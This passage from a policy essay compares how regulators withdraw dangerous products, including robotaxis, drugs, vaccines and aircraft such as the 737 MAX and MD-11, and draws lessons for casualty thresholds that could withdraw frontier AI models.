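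California's regulators instead looked at what had failed and whether the company had been open about it. Driving into a work zone is dangerous even if no workers are nearby, as is a steering arm that snaps on an empty road. Openness matters because the regulator relies on the company's data to judge every other incident, and a casualty threshold depends on the same data. An official who applied a causation test after seeing only the first part of the Cruise video might have blamed all of the woman's injuries on the driver who fled.

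Companies can fairly reply that this kind of discretion is unpredictable. Waymo had no published limit on work-zone incursions, and Cruise went from a negotiated fleet cut to a full suspension in about two months. Discretion can also make a regulator too lenient, as NHTSA was with the ignition switch in 2007.

Another objection is that regulators can punish a system with a good overall record. Waymo reports far fewer injury crashes than human drivers, and a freeway ban could cause more injuries than it prevents if passengers switch to human-driven cars. But Waymo's comparison excludes freeways, so it doesn't show that its freeway service was safer than human driving. The objection would be stronger if California had also taken the cars off city streets, where most of the evidence for their safety comes from.

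A regulator could make its decisions more predictable by publishing limits on specific dangerous failures. For example, a company might automatically lose access to freeways if three of its cars entered closed work zones after a recall meant to prevent that. Waymo would have reached this limit on 5 November, six days before the DMV acted. The DMV could have written such a rule in June 2026, once it knew about the problem, but the rule would have been much harder to think of before the first car entered a closed work zone. The DMV would also still have needed its general power to act, because a rule about work zones wouldn't have covered the car that tried to pass the Highway Patrol.

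## Drug withdrawals and trial stopping rules

US drug law, like US recall law, sets no number of deaths at which a product must leave the market. Regulators ask whether a drug's benefits still outweigh its harms for the people who take it. Suppose a headache pill and a cancer drug each have 100,000 users a year, and each kills ten of them. Regulators should probably withdraw the headache pill, because its users could take something safer. But if the cancer drug saves 2,000 of its users a year, withdrawing it would cause far more deaths than it prevented. Any fixed limit on deaths would lead to the same decision for both drugs, because they kill the same number of people.

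### How a drug loses its approval

Companies often withdraw a dangerous drug themselves, sometimes after pressure from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Under eCFR's *Withdrawal of approval of an application or abbreviated application*, the FDA can tell a company that a problem is serious enough to end sales and ask it to give up its right to a hearing. If the company agrees, the FDA withdraws the approval and publishes a summary of both sides' reasons.

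If the company refuses, the FDA can start formal proceedings, with a hearing if the company wants one. The agency needs only new evidence that means the drug is "not shown to be safe" for its approved use, not proof that the drug is dangerous, so the burden of proof stays roughly where it was before approval. The FDA can also act against a company that made false statements or repeatedly failed to file safety reports.

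Formal withdrawal proceedings can take many months, and the drug normally stays on sale in the meantime. But if the health secretary finds an "imminent hazard to the public health", they can suspend the approval immediately, and the hearing comes afterwards. The secretary has to make this decision personally.

### Phenformin

Joseph Califano was the first secretary to use this power, in 1977, against the diabetes drug phenformin. In some patients the drug caused lactic acidosis, a build-up of acid in the blood, which killed about half of those who developed it. In October 1976, the FDA's advisers had unanimously recommended removing the drug. A consumer organisation asked for an immediate suspension the following April, and the FDA began formal proceedings in May.

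The FDA estimated that phenformin would kill between four and 60 people a month, and that the normal proceedings to withdraw approval could take six to twelve months. Califano suspended the approval on 25 July. Seven doctors and six patients sued to keep the drug, arguing that "imminent hazard" meant a crisis and that much of the evidence was old. In *Memorandum and Order*, Judge Corcoran refused to block the suspension, reasoning that it was enough for serious harm to be likely before the normal proceedings could finish.

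Califano therefore had to consider how many deaths waiting would cause, rather than how many people had already died. He also had to consider how patients would cope without the drug, whether the formal proceedings would probably end in withdrawal anyway, and whether a milder measure would work. The manufacturers had changed the label in January, but Califano didn't expect this to reduce use quickly enough.

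The phenformin order gave patients and doctors 90 days to switch to other treatments. It also let a small number of patients keep taking the drug if its benefits outweighed the risks for them. An automatic threshold for AI might need similar exceptions. If a hospital relied on an AI system to read scans, for example, switching the system off before finding enough radiologists could harm patients.

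In the phenformin case, the FDA also gave something close to a benchmark rate. It estimated that the drug caused 125 to 2,000 deaths per million users a year, which it said was 5 to 80 times the rate for other widely used drugs that sometimes kill patients even when used properly. Both ends of this range imply a benchmark of 25 deaths per million users a year.

In the 1980s another health secretary, Margaret Heckler, judged two anti-inflammatory drugs, phenylbutazone and oxyphenbutazone, against the phenformin decision. The FDA's best estimate was that these drugs caused 16 deaths from blood disorders per million users. Pink Sheet's *Phenylbutazone/Oxyphenbutazone Labeling Revisions Requested by Heckler* reports that Heckler considered this acceptable by comparison and asked for new labels instead of suspending the drugs. She put phenformin's death rate at 60 to 1,000 per million users, about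 half the rates in the court's opinion, but the estimate for the other two drugs was well below both ranges.

A fixed limit would have been hard to apply to phenformin because officials would still have had to decide which estimate of its death rate to believe. The highest estimate was 16 times the lowest, and a limit of 500 deaths per million would have fallen in the middle of the range.

### From the first death to withdrawal

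Regulators can take years to act on reports of deaths. Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2015), in *Delays in the post-marketing withdrawal of drugs to which deaths have been attributed*, searched World Health Organization lists, regulators' websites, medical databases and textbooks for drugs withdrawn from 1950 to 2013. They found 407, and deaths were a documented reason for withdrawing 95 of them. For the 81 of those 95 that went on sale after 1950, they measured the time from the first reported death to the first withdrawal in any country.

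| Time from first reported death to first withdrawal | Drugs |
|---|---|
| Up to 1 year | 31 (38%) |
| 1 to 2 years | 12 (15%) |
| More than 2 years | 38 (47%) |

This delay didn't shorten over the six decades, even though the first death became known sooner for newer drugs. It averaged four years for drugs that killed people at normal doses, and 13 years for those that killed through overdose.

Weak evidence probably explains part of the delay. For 79 of the 95 drugs, the decision to withdraw relied on case reports, which describe what happened to individual patients. Only eight decisions drew on randomised trials. A case report often can't show whether a patient died from the drug or from the illness it was meant to treat. The same team found a similar pattern among 462 products withdrawn because of side effects, fatal or not, where the evidence was anecdotal in 72% of cases (Onakpoya,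 Heneghan and Aronson, 2016, *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*).

In the earlier paper, Onakpoya and colleagues suggest that an agency could temporarily suspend a drug after a reported death while it looks for other cases. They don't think a single report would necessarily justify withdrawal. Their data can't show how well such a rule would work, because every drug in the study eventually left the market somewhere. Many useful drugs also have deaths reported against them, and the rule would suspend those too. To estimate how many false alarms it would cause, a researcher would have to include drugs that regulators rightly left on sale.

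Regulators also reach different conclusions about the same drug. Doctors first reported a death from the painkiller metamizole in 1952, but no country withdrew it until Norway and Sweden did in 1974. Sweden allowed it back in 1995 and withdrew it again in 1999, while other countries kept it on sale with new warnings. At least 16 of the 95 drugs remained available in some countries after others had withdrawn them. Some of these differences may be justified, since a side effect can be more common in one population than in another, and a poor country may have no affordable alternative.

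### Fast action on a few cases

Vaccine regulators often act much faster, partly because vaccines are given to healthy people. In August 1998 the FDA licensed RotaShield, a vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in young children. By early July 1999 the US reporting system had received 15 reports of vaccinated babies with intussusception, a blockage that occurs when one part of the bowel slides into another. All 15 recovered, but the CDC recommended that doctors suspend use of the vaccine. The manufacturer withdrew it in October.

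Babies had received about 1.5 million doses, and the CDC calculated that 14 to 16 babies would have developed the condition by chance within a week of a dose. The system had received only 12 reports of babies who fell ill that soon, too few to trigger a threshold that compared reports with the expected number.

The CDC acted anyway because doctors report only some of the cases they see, most of the babies had fallen ill soon after their first dose, and early data from two other studies also suggested a higher risk. Later research put the risk at roughly one in 10,000 vaccinated babies.

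That risk was hard to justify in the United States, where rotavirus killed only a few dozen children a year. But rotavirus killed hundreds of thousands in poorer countries, where the vaccine could have prevented far more deaths than it caused. After the US withdrawal, the vaccine never came into general use in those countries, and the next rotavirus vaccines weren't widely available until 2006. A casualty threshold in one rich country could similarly deprive other countries of a useful AI system if the developer then stopped offering it everywhere.

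In April 2021 the FDA and the CDC recommended pausing use of Johnson & Johnson's COVID-19 vaccine after even fewer cases. Six women had developed blood clots in the brain together with low levels of platelets, the blood cells that help clots form, and one of them had died. Americans had received about 6.8 million doses, so the reported rate was less than one case per million doses.

Six cases were enough because this combination is extremely rare without a vaccine, and European regulators had just linked a similar vaccine from AstraZeneca to the same condition. Doctors also needed an urgent warning, because the usual treatment for clots, heparin, could make these patients worse. Six ordinary heart attacks among millions of vaccinated people would have been almost no evidence that the vaccine was causing harm. A casualty threshold for AI could likewise be much lower for a kind of death that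 hardly ever happens without the system.

The pause lasted ten days. By then investigators had found 15 cases, three of them fatal, among about 8 million doses. The CDC estimated that a million doses given to women under 50 would cause about seven clotting cases and prevent about 300 hospital admissions and six deaths from COVID-19. The balance was much better for older women, who had a lower risk of clots and a higher risk of dying from the disease. The agencies lifted the pause and added a warning.

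As other COVID-19 vaccines became plentiful, there was less reason to accept the risk of clots. In May 2022 the FDA limited the vaccine mostly to adults who couldn't or wouldn't take another one, and in June 2023 it revoked the authorisation at the company's request.

### Elevidys and Ixchiq

In 2025 the FDA took action against two products after a few deaths, and in both cases the number of deaths counted depended on the test for attributing them to the product. Elevidys is a gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, an inherited disease that gradually destroys the muscles. Two boys who could no longer walk died of liver failure after receiving it. In June its manufacturer, Sarepta, stopped supplying it to patients who couldn't walk.

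The FDA then learned of a third death from liver failure. This patient was an adult with a different disease who had been in a trial of another Sarepta therapy. AABB's *Sarepta Pauses Gene Therapy Shipments Following Patient Deaths* (2025) explains that both products used the same type of virus to carry genes into the body.

On 18 July the FDA halted Sarepta's trials for limb girdle muscular dystrophy, the adult patient's disease, and asked the company to stop all shipments of Elevidys. Sarepta refused at first but agreed within days. The FDA can halt a trial if participants face an unreasonable and significant risk. It only requested that Sarepta stop shipping Elevidys, which was already approved, although it could have tried to suspend the licence.

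Under a casualty threshold, two deaths would have counted against Elevidys, or three if the count included a related therapy. The FDA was also investigating a possible fourth, that of an eight-year-old boy who died on 7 June. According to Sarepta (2025), the agency concluded that the boy's death was unrelated to the treatment, and on 28 July it allowed shipments to resume for patients who could walk. If a fourth death had automatically revoked its approval, Elevidys would have lost approval over a death it didn't cause.

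In November 2025 the FDA removed Elevidys's approval for patients who couldn't walk and kept it for those aged four and older who could. The patients who lost access appeared to face more risk for less certain benefit, since the two Elevidys deaths had occurred in this group and Sarepta had not yet confirmed that the therapy helped them. The FDA also required its most prominent type of warning, recommended weekly liver tests for at least three months after treatment, and ordered a study of about 200 patients. Elevidys was still on the market in July 2026, but its sales were declining, as Fidler (2026) reported in *Sarepta, in search of a turnaround, taps ex-AbbVie exec Severino as CEO*.

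The FDA suspended the US licence for the vaccine Ixchiq on 22 August 2025, 16 days after lifting a pause on its use in people aged 60 and over. The vaccine contains a weakened form of the chikungunya virus, which mosquitoes spread and which causes fever and joint pain. The FDA and the CDC had recommended the pause on 9 May, according to the FDA's list of its safety decisions. The FDA approved a new label when it lifted the pause on 6 August.

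In its letter suspending the licence for the chikungunya vaccine Ixchiq, the FDA (2025) cited 32 reports of serious side effects, including 21 hospitalisations and three deaths. Tests had found the vaccine strain of the virus in one of the people who died. CIDRAP's *FDA suspends license for chikungunya vaccine Ixchiq over serious safety concerns* reports that the agency directly attributed only this death to the vaccine. The death count under a casualty threshold would have been either one or three, depending on how much proof of causation the threshold required. Only seven of the 32 reports came from the United States, so the casualty count would also have depended on whether foreign cases were included.

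Since approving the new label, the FDA had learned of four additional reports of serious adverse events. One concerned a 55-year-old man who had possible inflammation of the brain or its lining and whose only known health condition was high blood pressure. The agency also noted that no confirmatory study had yet verified the vaccine's benefit. The decision may have been reasonable, but the manufacturer, Valneva, could hardly have predicted it from the new label.

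The suspension took effect the same afternoon. Only the health secretary can use the imminent-hazard power against ordinary drugs, but vaccines come under separate rules, and the FDA had delegated the power to suspend their licences to the head of its vaccine centre. Valneva gave up its US application in January 2026 (Valneva, 2026), and the FDA revoked the licence at the company's request on 29 January (*Biologics License Voluntary Revocation/Release of Postmarketing Requirements and Commitment*, 2026). A spokesperson told Fierce Pharma that the decision was permanent (*Valneva withdraws chikungunya vaccine Ixchiq from US amid new FDA investigation*).

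Britain followed in October 2026, when the UK medicines regulator concluded that the vaccine's benefits for UK travellers no longer outweighed the risks, and advised them to consider another vaccine and avoid mosquito bites (MHRA, *IXCHIQ Chikungunya vaccine*, 2026). The decision relied on already known safety data, according to Valneva (2026), and didn't affect the vaccine's authorisations in the EU, Canada or Brazil. People who live where chikungunya is common may have more to gain from the vaccine than someone on a two-week holiday.

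### Stopping rules in clinical trials

Before the first patient in a clinical trial receives a drug, researchers often write down how many serious side effects would pause the trial. They also define which side effects count, how severe they have to be and how soon after treatment they have to occur.

A hypothetical trial plans to treat 20 patients with a new cancer drug. The researchers would accept serious liver damage in 10% of patients, but not in 30%. Their rule pauses enrolment if three of the first ten patients develop it. If the true risk is 10%, the chance of a pause is 7%. If the true risk is 30%, the chance is 62%, so enrolment would continue more than a third of the time despite the unacceptable risk.

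The researchers can improve the rule by adding a second limit of five cases among all 20 patients:

| True risk of serious liver damage | Chance of a pause with the first limit only | Chance of a pause with both limits |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7% | 9% |
| 30% | 62% | 81% |

The second limit catches many of the dangers that the first one misses and causes few extra false alarms. Researchers can also check after every patient, using sequential tests like those used for robotaxis.

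Such a rule works well only if side effects appear quickly. If a trial treats two patients a week and liver damage takes six weeks to appear, about 12 more patients will receive the drug between the third harmful dose and the third visible case. Researchers can reduce this number by waiting longer between patients, especially at the start of a trial.

When the trial reaches its limit, enrolment stops automatically, but what happens next is usually a matter of judgement. Many trials have an independent monitoring board of doctors and statisticians with no stake in the result. The board can see who received the drug and who received a placebo, while the researchers and the company usually can't. It may recommend resuming the trial, lowering the dose, excluding patients with weak livers or ending the trial. The company or other sponsor normally makes the final decision, but would find it hard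 to justify ignoring a safety warning.

Boards can also recommend stopping a trial before it reaches any fixed limit, and they can detect harm that doctors would never notice in ordinary practice. In the 1980s many doctors gave heart attack survivors encainide or flecainide, two drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats, expecting them to prevent sudden deaths. When researchers compared the drugs with a placebo in a large trial, 56 of 730 patients on the drugs died, versus 22 of 725 on the placebo. Researchers ended that part of the trial early, in 1989, on the board's advice.

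Doctors had not seen the danger because heart patients often die even without the drugs, just as some chatbot users would die by suicide even if they had never used a chatbot. The trial revealed the danger because it assigned the drugs at random, so the two groups were otherwise alike.

AI developers could copy much of the design of drug trials when they first release a system. A hospital could let an AI system help prioritise emergency patients on randomly chosen days, record what happens to every patient, and stop using the system if serious delays on those days exceed delays on other days by a set number. The hospital would know how many patients the system had affected, and an outside board could review the cases before the hospital started using it again. A general release has no complete list of users and no comparison group, so the same threshold would be much less reliable.

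### The return of natalizumab

The FDA approved natalizumab (Tysabri), a drug for multiple sclerosis, in November 2004. Three months later its manufacturers, Biogen Idec and Elan, suspended sales because trial patients had developed progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy (PML), a brain infection that often kills or severely disables people.

Researchers then examined about 3,000 people who had taken natalizumab in trials. They confirmed three cases of PML, two of them fatal, which suggested a risk of about one in 1,000 over 18 months of treatment. But the drug reduced relapses of multiple sclerosis by about two-thirds compared with a placebo, and many patients had no other treatment that worked as well. Some told the FDA's advisers they were willing to accept the risk.

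The FDA allowed natalizumab sales to resume in June 2006 but required doctors, infusion centres and patients to register in a monitoring programme. Doctors had to check each patient after three months, after six months and then every six months. They could generally prescribe natalizumab only on its own, because the two multiple sclerosis patients with PML had also been taking another drug that affects the immune system.

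The restrictions didn't eliminate PML. By early 2012 doctors had diagnosed it in 212 of nearly 100,000 patients treated since the drug's approval, and 46 of them had died. The rate was about twice the original estimate, partly because patients had been taking the drug for longer. If three cases had permanently ended the authorisation, these patients would not have developed PML, but tens of thousands of others would have lost an effective treatment.

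By then researchers also knew much more about which patients were in danger. The risk of PML was below one in 10,000 for patients without antibodies to the virus that causes it, and about one in 90 for those who had the antibodies, had previously taken immunosuppressants and had been on natalizumab for more than two years. In January 2012 the FDA added the antibody test to the drug's label so that doctors could consider each patient's risk.

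## Aircraft groundings and forecasts of future accidents

Aviation regulators can ground an aircraft type before anyone has died. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) forecasts how many people a known fault would kill if nobody fixed it, and compares the forecast with guideline values. A forecast above a guideline value doesn't automatically ground the aircraft.

### Who can ground an aircraft

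The FAA has three main ways to ground a type:

- **Airworthiness directive:** a binding rule about an unsafe condition. It can require an inspection within months or ban all flights until a repair. The FAA normally asks for public comment first, but it can send an emergency directive straight to operators.
- **Emergency order:** an immediate ban that skips the usual rule-making. The FAA used one for the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019.
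- **Suspension of the type certificate:** the certificate is the authorisation for the design itself. The FAA suspended the McDonnell Douglas DC-10's in 1979.

The FAA can issue a directive only if it finds that an unsafe condition exists in an aircraft and is likely to exist or develop in others of the same design. It doesn't need casualties, or even a known cause. When it grounded the MD-11 in November 2025, it said the condition behind a fatal crash "is likely to exist" in other MD-11s, although investigators were still working out why an engine had come off, according to Bloomberg Government's *FAA Says Cause of UPS Jet’s Engine, Pylon Detachment Under Probe* (2025).

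Other countries can ground their own airlines' aircraft and close their airspace to an aircraft type without waiting for the FAA. Within the FAA, only the administrator can ground an aircraft. The agency's engineers have no numerical threshold for recommending a grounding, "nor should they", according to the National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022), which Congress requested after the 737 MAX crashes.

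### How the FAA forecasts deaths

The FAA's forecasting method for airliners is the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM). The agency has used it since 2011 and released a draft revision for comment in March 2025, as the trade group MARPA reported in *FAA Publishes Risk Assessment Guidance for Public Comment* (2025). For a fault that is equally likely at any age, the draft FAA's *Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM) Handbook* gives this formula:

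Expected deaths = F × U × Σ × T × CP × FIR × EO

| Symbol | Meaning | Invented example: a valve that sticks |
|---|---|---|
| F | How often the fault occurs | Once per million flight hours |
| U | Flying time per aircraft | 8 hours a day |
| Σ | Number of aircraft | 500 |
| T | Time until the fleet retires | 20 years (7,300 days) |
| CP | Probability that the fault leads to a crash | 1 in 1,000 |
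| FIR | Average share of the people on board who die in such a crash | 0.8 |
| EO | People on board a full aircraft | 200 |

The 500 aircraft will fly 29.2 million hours, so about 29 valves will stick. On average, these will cause 0.029 crashes and 4.7 deaths. There will probably be no crash, but the FAA treats the valve as a possible safety issue because the average of 4.7 deaths is above its guideline of three.

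A small but dangerous fleet might kill few people in total because it rarely flies. A separate calculation, meant to protect passengers on such fleets, leaves out fleet size and gives one person's risk per flight hour as F × CP × FIR. For the valve, this risk is less than one in a billion.

The draft handbook has the following guideline values for aircraft with room for at least 150 people:

| Forecast | Guideline value | Use |
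|---|---|---|
| Deaths over the fleet's remaining life without a required fix | 3 | Deciding whether there is a safety issue |
| Individual risk without a required fix | 1 in 10 million per flight hour | Deciding whether there is a safety issue |
| Deaths before the fix is in place | 3, or 1 for the initial response to a catastrophic airline accident | Setting the deadline for the fix |
| Individual risk before the fix is in place | 1 in a million per flight hour | Considering urgent action |
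| Individual risk before the fix is in place | 1 in 100,000 per flight hour | Aircraft should not carry commercial passengers |

For smaller aircraft, the FAA replaces the limit of three deaths with one of 0.02 "weighted events". A crash that kills everyone on board counts as one event, and a crash that kills half of them counts as half. Under the 2011 handbook, the FAA also applied the 0.02 limit to large airliners when deciding whether there was a safety issue.

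Cracks and other wear need a different calculation because they become more likely with age. The FAA estimates how many aircraft will develop a given defect and multiplies this by the chance that inspectors miss it. Under its standard assumptions for fatigue cracks in aluminium, the risk per flight rises eightfold when an aircraft's age doubles, so a long safe record is weak evidence that an old fleet is still safe.

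The row for one in 100,000 comes close to a grounding threshold, but FAA engineers can't treat it as automatic. The draft describes the values as guidelines that don't "limit or compel safety action", because the quality of the estimates varies widely. If one in 2,000 stuck valves caused a crash, rather than one in 1,000, the forecast would fall to 2.3 deaths, below the guideline. Engineers may have no good way to tell these two probabilities apart.

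The National Academies found that the FAA compared only its best estimate with the guideline and gave little weight to the estimate's uncertainty. The FAA had no documented process for independent experts to check the results, and it had only one specialist in the method after its creator retired. The draft recommends testing higher and lower values for one or two inputs, but warns against setting every input to its worst value at once. This avoids exaggerated forecasts but could hide the danger if several estimates are too optimistic.

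### The 737 MAX

The FAA approved the 737 MAX in March 2017. The aircraft had new software, called MCAS, that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. The software relied on one sensor at a time, so a faulty sensor could make it push the nose down repeatedly.

On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed 13 minutes after taking off from Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. According to the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *Final Committee Report*, a repair company had supplied a sensor that was wrong by 21 degrees, and mechanics installed it without detecting the error. The 737 MAX stayed in service, and on 7 November the FAA issued an emergency directive telling pilots how to respond if a faulty sensor pushed the nose down.

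In December the FAA's TARAM analysis forecast about 15 further fatal accidents over the life of the fleet if the MCAS software was not fixed. Since nearly everyone aboard would probably die in each one, that was about 750 times the guideline of 0.02 weighted events. The FAA decided that MCAS needed a fix but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on it.

A rough reconstruction shows how the agency could accept both the forecast and the delay. Boeing had orders for about 5,000 MAX aircraft. If each flew for 30 years, 15 accidents would mean one for every 10,000 years of flying by a single aircraft. Only about 350 were in service at the end of 2018, so that fleet would average one crash every 29 years. At 175 deaths per crash, expected deaths over the next 90 days would be about 1.5. They would reach three, the guideline that applied while a fix was under way, after roughly 180 days.

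The draft handbook's stricter guideline of one death after an airline accident would have shortened this period to about 60 days. Counted from early December, it would have ended about a month before the second crash. The FAA could still have let the aircraft fly, but officials would have had to justify exceeding the guideline.

Under the draft handbook, analysts must also check their estimates against past accidents. The MAX fleet had flown roughly 150 aircraft-years before the Lion Air crash. At a rate of one crash per 10,000 aircraft-years, the expected number of crashes in that time was 0.015, but one had happened. This mismatch was a good reason to doubt the estimate, although the crash could still have been bad luck, especially since the FAA did this analysis only because a crash had happened.

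The forecast depended heavily on CP, the probability that a sensor fault would lead to a crash, and therefore on how well pilots would cope. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator and described the result as "catastrophic". The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee found that Boeing didn't give the FAA this test result. In February 2019 the FAA's head of aviation safety, Ali Bahrami, told members of Congress that the Lion Air crash was a "one off" and blamed the pilots.

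On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed six minutes after take-off and killed all 157 people on board. China grounded the model the next day, and the European Union followed on 12 March. The FAA waited until 13 March, when satellite data and evidence from the wreckage suggested that the crash had the same cause as the Lion Air 737 MAX crash of October 2018.

The grounding lasted 20 months in the United States. Boeing changed MCAS so that it compares two sensors, activates only once each time they detect a steep angle, and can't overpower the pilots. The FAA lifted its order in November 2020 but required airlines to update each aircraft and train pilots in a simulator before carrying passengers. Chinese airlines didn't resume passenger flights with the MAX until January 2023.

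### What a casualty threshold would have done

A threshold of one fatal crash, whatever the cause, would have grounded the MAX in October 2018 and saved the 157 people who died in the second crash. The same threshold could have failed if it had required proof that the design caused the crash, because Indonesian investigators didn't publish their final report on the Lion Air crash until October 2019, seven months after the second crash. A rule that required only a plausible design fault might have worked, because flight data had pointed to the sensor and the software by November 2018.

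The Lion Air crash would have triggered a limit of 150 deaths but not one of 200. A limit on deaths also treats the same fault differently in large and small aircraft, because two full 100-seat aircraft would have to crash to reach 200 deaths.

Grounding a popular airliner type after a single crash would be impractical. In recent years, airlines worldwide have had roughly one fatal accident per five million flights. At that rate, a type that makes ten million flights a year would average two fatal accidents a year and have only a 14% chance of a year without one. Many of these crashes would be unrelated to the aircraft's design.

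A narrower rule could ground a type after any fatal crash in its first million flights. At the same accident rate, a safe new type would have an 18% chance of being grounded unnecessarily. The rule would have grounded the MAX after its first crash, since the fleet had made well under a million flights. Whether the rule would be worthwhile depends on how long regulators would need to clear a safe aircraft.

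### Other groundings

| Aircraft | What happened | Deaths | Time until grounding | Time grounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DC-10, 1979 | An engine came off during take-off | 273 | 12 days | 5 weeks |
| Concorde, 2000 | Debris from a burst tyre led to a fuel fire | 113 | Air France: 1 day; British Airways: 3 weeks | Over a year |
| Boeing 787, 2013 | Batteries overheated on two aircraft | 0 | 9 days after the first, same day as the second | 3 months |
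| 737 MAX 9, 2024 | A panel blew out in flight | 0 | 1 day | About 3 weeks |
| MD-11, 2025 | An engine came off during take-off | 15 | 4 days | 6 months |

The number of deaths doesn't explain how quickly regulators acted. The FAA took longer to suspend the DC-10's certificate, after 273 deaths, than to ground the two Boeing models whose failures had caused no deaths. It first ordered inspections of the DC-10, then suspended the certificate after mechanics found cracks in aircraft that had passed inspection.

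The FAA didn't ground the DC-10 after an even deadlier crash in 1974, when a cargo door came open on a Turkish Airlines flight near Paris and all 346 people on board died. It only ordered changes to the door. A door had also blown open on a DC-10 over Canada in 1972, without killing anyone, and the FAA had accepted voluntary changes by the manufacturer instead of issuing a directive. Stronger action then would probably have prevented the Paris crash.

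Concorde also had a record of near misses. Investigators counted 57 earlier tyre failures, six of which had punctured fuel tanks. Concorde had made about 80,000 flights before its only fatal crash. At the ordinary rate of one fatal accident per five million flights, the chance of at least one in that many flights would be 1.6%. French and British regulators withdrew its certificates after concluding that a burst tyre alone could destroy the aircraft.

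The FAA grounded the Boeing 787 after battery failures that killed no one. Boeing had estimated that a battery would produce smoke less than once in ten million flight hours, but two did so within the fleet's first 100,000 hours. If Boeing's estimate had been right, the chance of at least two such events would have been about one in 20,000. The FAA therefore had strong evidence that its approval relied on a false assumption. The aircraft returned to service before investigators had established why the batteries failed, because Boeing had added insulation and a steel box that could contain a fire.

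In January 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9, leaving a hole the size of a door. Nobody was sitting in the two nearest seats, but if passengers had been there, the blowout could easily have killed someone. The aircraft had left the factory without four bolts that should have held the panel in place, and airlines found loose bolts on other aircraft during inspections of their fleets.

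### The MD-11

A UPS cargo plane, an MD-11, crashed in Louisville, Kentucky, on 4 November 2025 after its left engine and the pylon attaching it to the wing came off during take-off. The crash killed all three people on board and 12 on the ground. Four days later, the FAA banned MD-11 flights until operators had inspected the aircraft and made any necessary repairs using an FAA-approved method. The agency soon extended the ban to the DC-10, an older aircraft with a similar design, according to CAPA's *FedEx working with Boeing and FAA to return MD-11s to service*.

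Investigators found fatigue cracks in a bearing that helped hold the pylon to the wing. In 2011 Boeing had told operators about four failures of the same part on three aircraft, but had concluded that a failure wouldn't endanger a flight. UPS never required the detailed inspections that Boeing recommended, according to the Associated Press' *UPS never required detailed inspection of part that failed before engine flew* (2026). UPS replied that it had relied on Boeing's guidance, according to Betz's *UPS says Boeing guidance led carrier not to adopt enhanced MD-11 inspections* (2026).

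A limit of three bearing failures could have led to mandatory inspections 14 years before the crash. However, someone would first have had to decide to count bearing failures, which was unlikely while Boeing considered them harmless. TARAM would have had the same weakness. If engineers had based CP on Boeing's judgement, the forecast would have been close to zero deaths.

In April 2026 Louisville's congressman urged the FAA to ground the MD-11 permanently (McGarvey, 2026). The FAA instead approved a Boeing procedure for reinforcing the pylons, and FedEx resumed flights in May (AirlineGeeks, *FedEx Resumes MD-11 Flights*). UPS had already retired its MD-11s in January. By early December FedEx was flying 24 of its 28 MD-11s, which are 33 years old on average (*FedEx bestellt Boeing 777F und 777-8F*, 2026). It plans to retire them by 2032 (Reuters, *FedEx orders 16 Boeing cargo jets ahead of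 MD-11 retirement*, 2026).

### Engine-shutdown limits

Aviation does have a numerical safety limit with a set consequence, but it counts engine shutdowns instead of casualties. Twin-engine airliners normally have to stay within an hour's flight, on one engine, of a suitable airport. To cross oceans by more direct routes, an airline needs an extra authorisation known as ETOPS (extended operations). US rules then limit how often its engines may shut down in flight, averaged over the previous 12 months:

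| Longest permitted flight to an airport on one engine | Shutdowns per 1,000 engine hours |
|---|---|
| Up to 2 hours | 0.05 |
| Over 2 and up to 3 hours (slightly longer in the North Pacific) | 0.03 |
| Longer | 0.02 |

If an airline exceeds its limit, it must review its operations for common causes and systemic errors, and report its findings and any corrective action to the FAA within 30 days. The FAA can restrict or withdraw the airline's ETOPS authorisation, but this isn't automatic. A separate rule covers engine and aircraft problems across several airlines. It requires the manufacturer to monitor the worldwide shutdown rate and tell operators how to keep it low enough.

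The limits are meant to prevent the loss of both engines far from land, which almost never happens. If a twin-engine aircraft flies for ten hours and its engines have a rate of 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 engine hours, the chance of losing one engine is 2 × 10 × 0.00002, or 0.0004. The chance that the other fails during a three-hour diversion to an airport is 0.00006. Multiplying the two gives about one double failure in 40 million flights. At a rate of 0.05, it would be about one in seven million.

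Regulators can measure the rate of single engine shutdowns long before they have enough double failures to count. But multiplying single-shutdown rates to estimate the rate of double failures works only if the engines fail independently. In 1983 mechanics left oil seals off all three engines of an Eastern Air Lines jet. All three stopped during the flight, and the crew restarted one and landed safely. A low shutdown rate gives little protection against this kind of mistake, so the required review looks for common causes. Identical copies of an AI system pose a similar problem, since the backup may fail for the same reason as the original.

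The mild consequence also makes sense for small airlines. An airline with two twin-engine aircraft that each fly 5,000 hours a year has 20,000 engine hours, so a single shutdown gives a rate of 0.05 per 1,000 engine hours, which exceeds both of the stricter limits. Under automatic revocation, many small airlines would lose approval through bad luck, whereas a review would be much less disruptive and may find a real problem.

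The FAA can restrict long routes based on a forecast, before any airline exceeds a limit. In April 2018, it required some Boeing 787s with Rolls-Royce engines to stay within 140 minutes of an airport, down from 330. Engineers had found that if one engine shut down, hours of high thrust could crack blades in the other. The aircraft could still carry passengers, but not on the most remote routes.

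## What would withdraw a frontier AI model

US companies can release frontier models without anyone's approval, so officials would have no authorisation to revoke if a model killed people. Several state laws and a federal bill include a figure of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, but none of them ends a deployment when actual casualties reach that figure.

### Permission in the United States, the EU and China

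New York and Illinois come closest to requiring permission in the United States. From 1 January 2027, a frontier developer with annual revenue of more than $500 million can't develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in either state without filing a disclosure statement and paying a share of the regulator's costs.

Under New York's final text (New York State Senate, 2026), the statement covers the company rather than its models, listing the developer's names, offices, main owners and contact people. The law gives the regulator no power to cancel the statement after an accident. A company that never files one faces a fine of $1,000 a day, on top of any costs it owes.

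The EU doesn't require approval for general-purpose models either. A company that trains a model with more than 10^25 computing operations has to notify the European Commission, assess the model's risks and reduce them. Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, the Commission can later "request" that a company restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. A company that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

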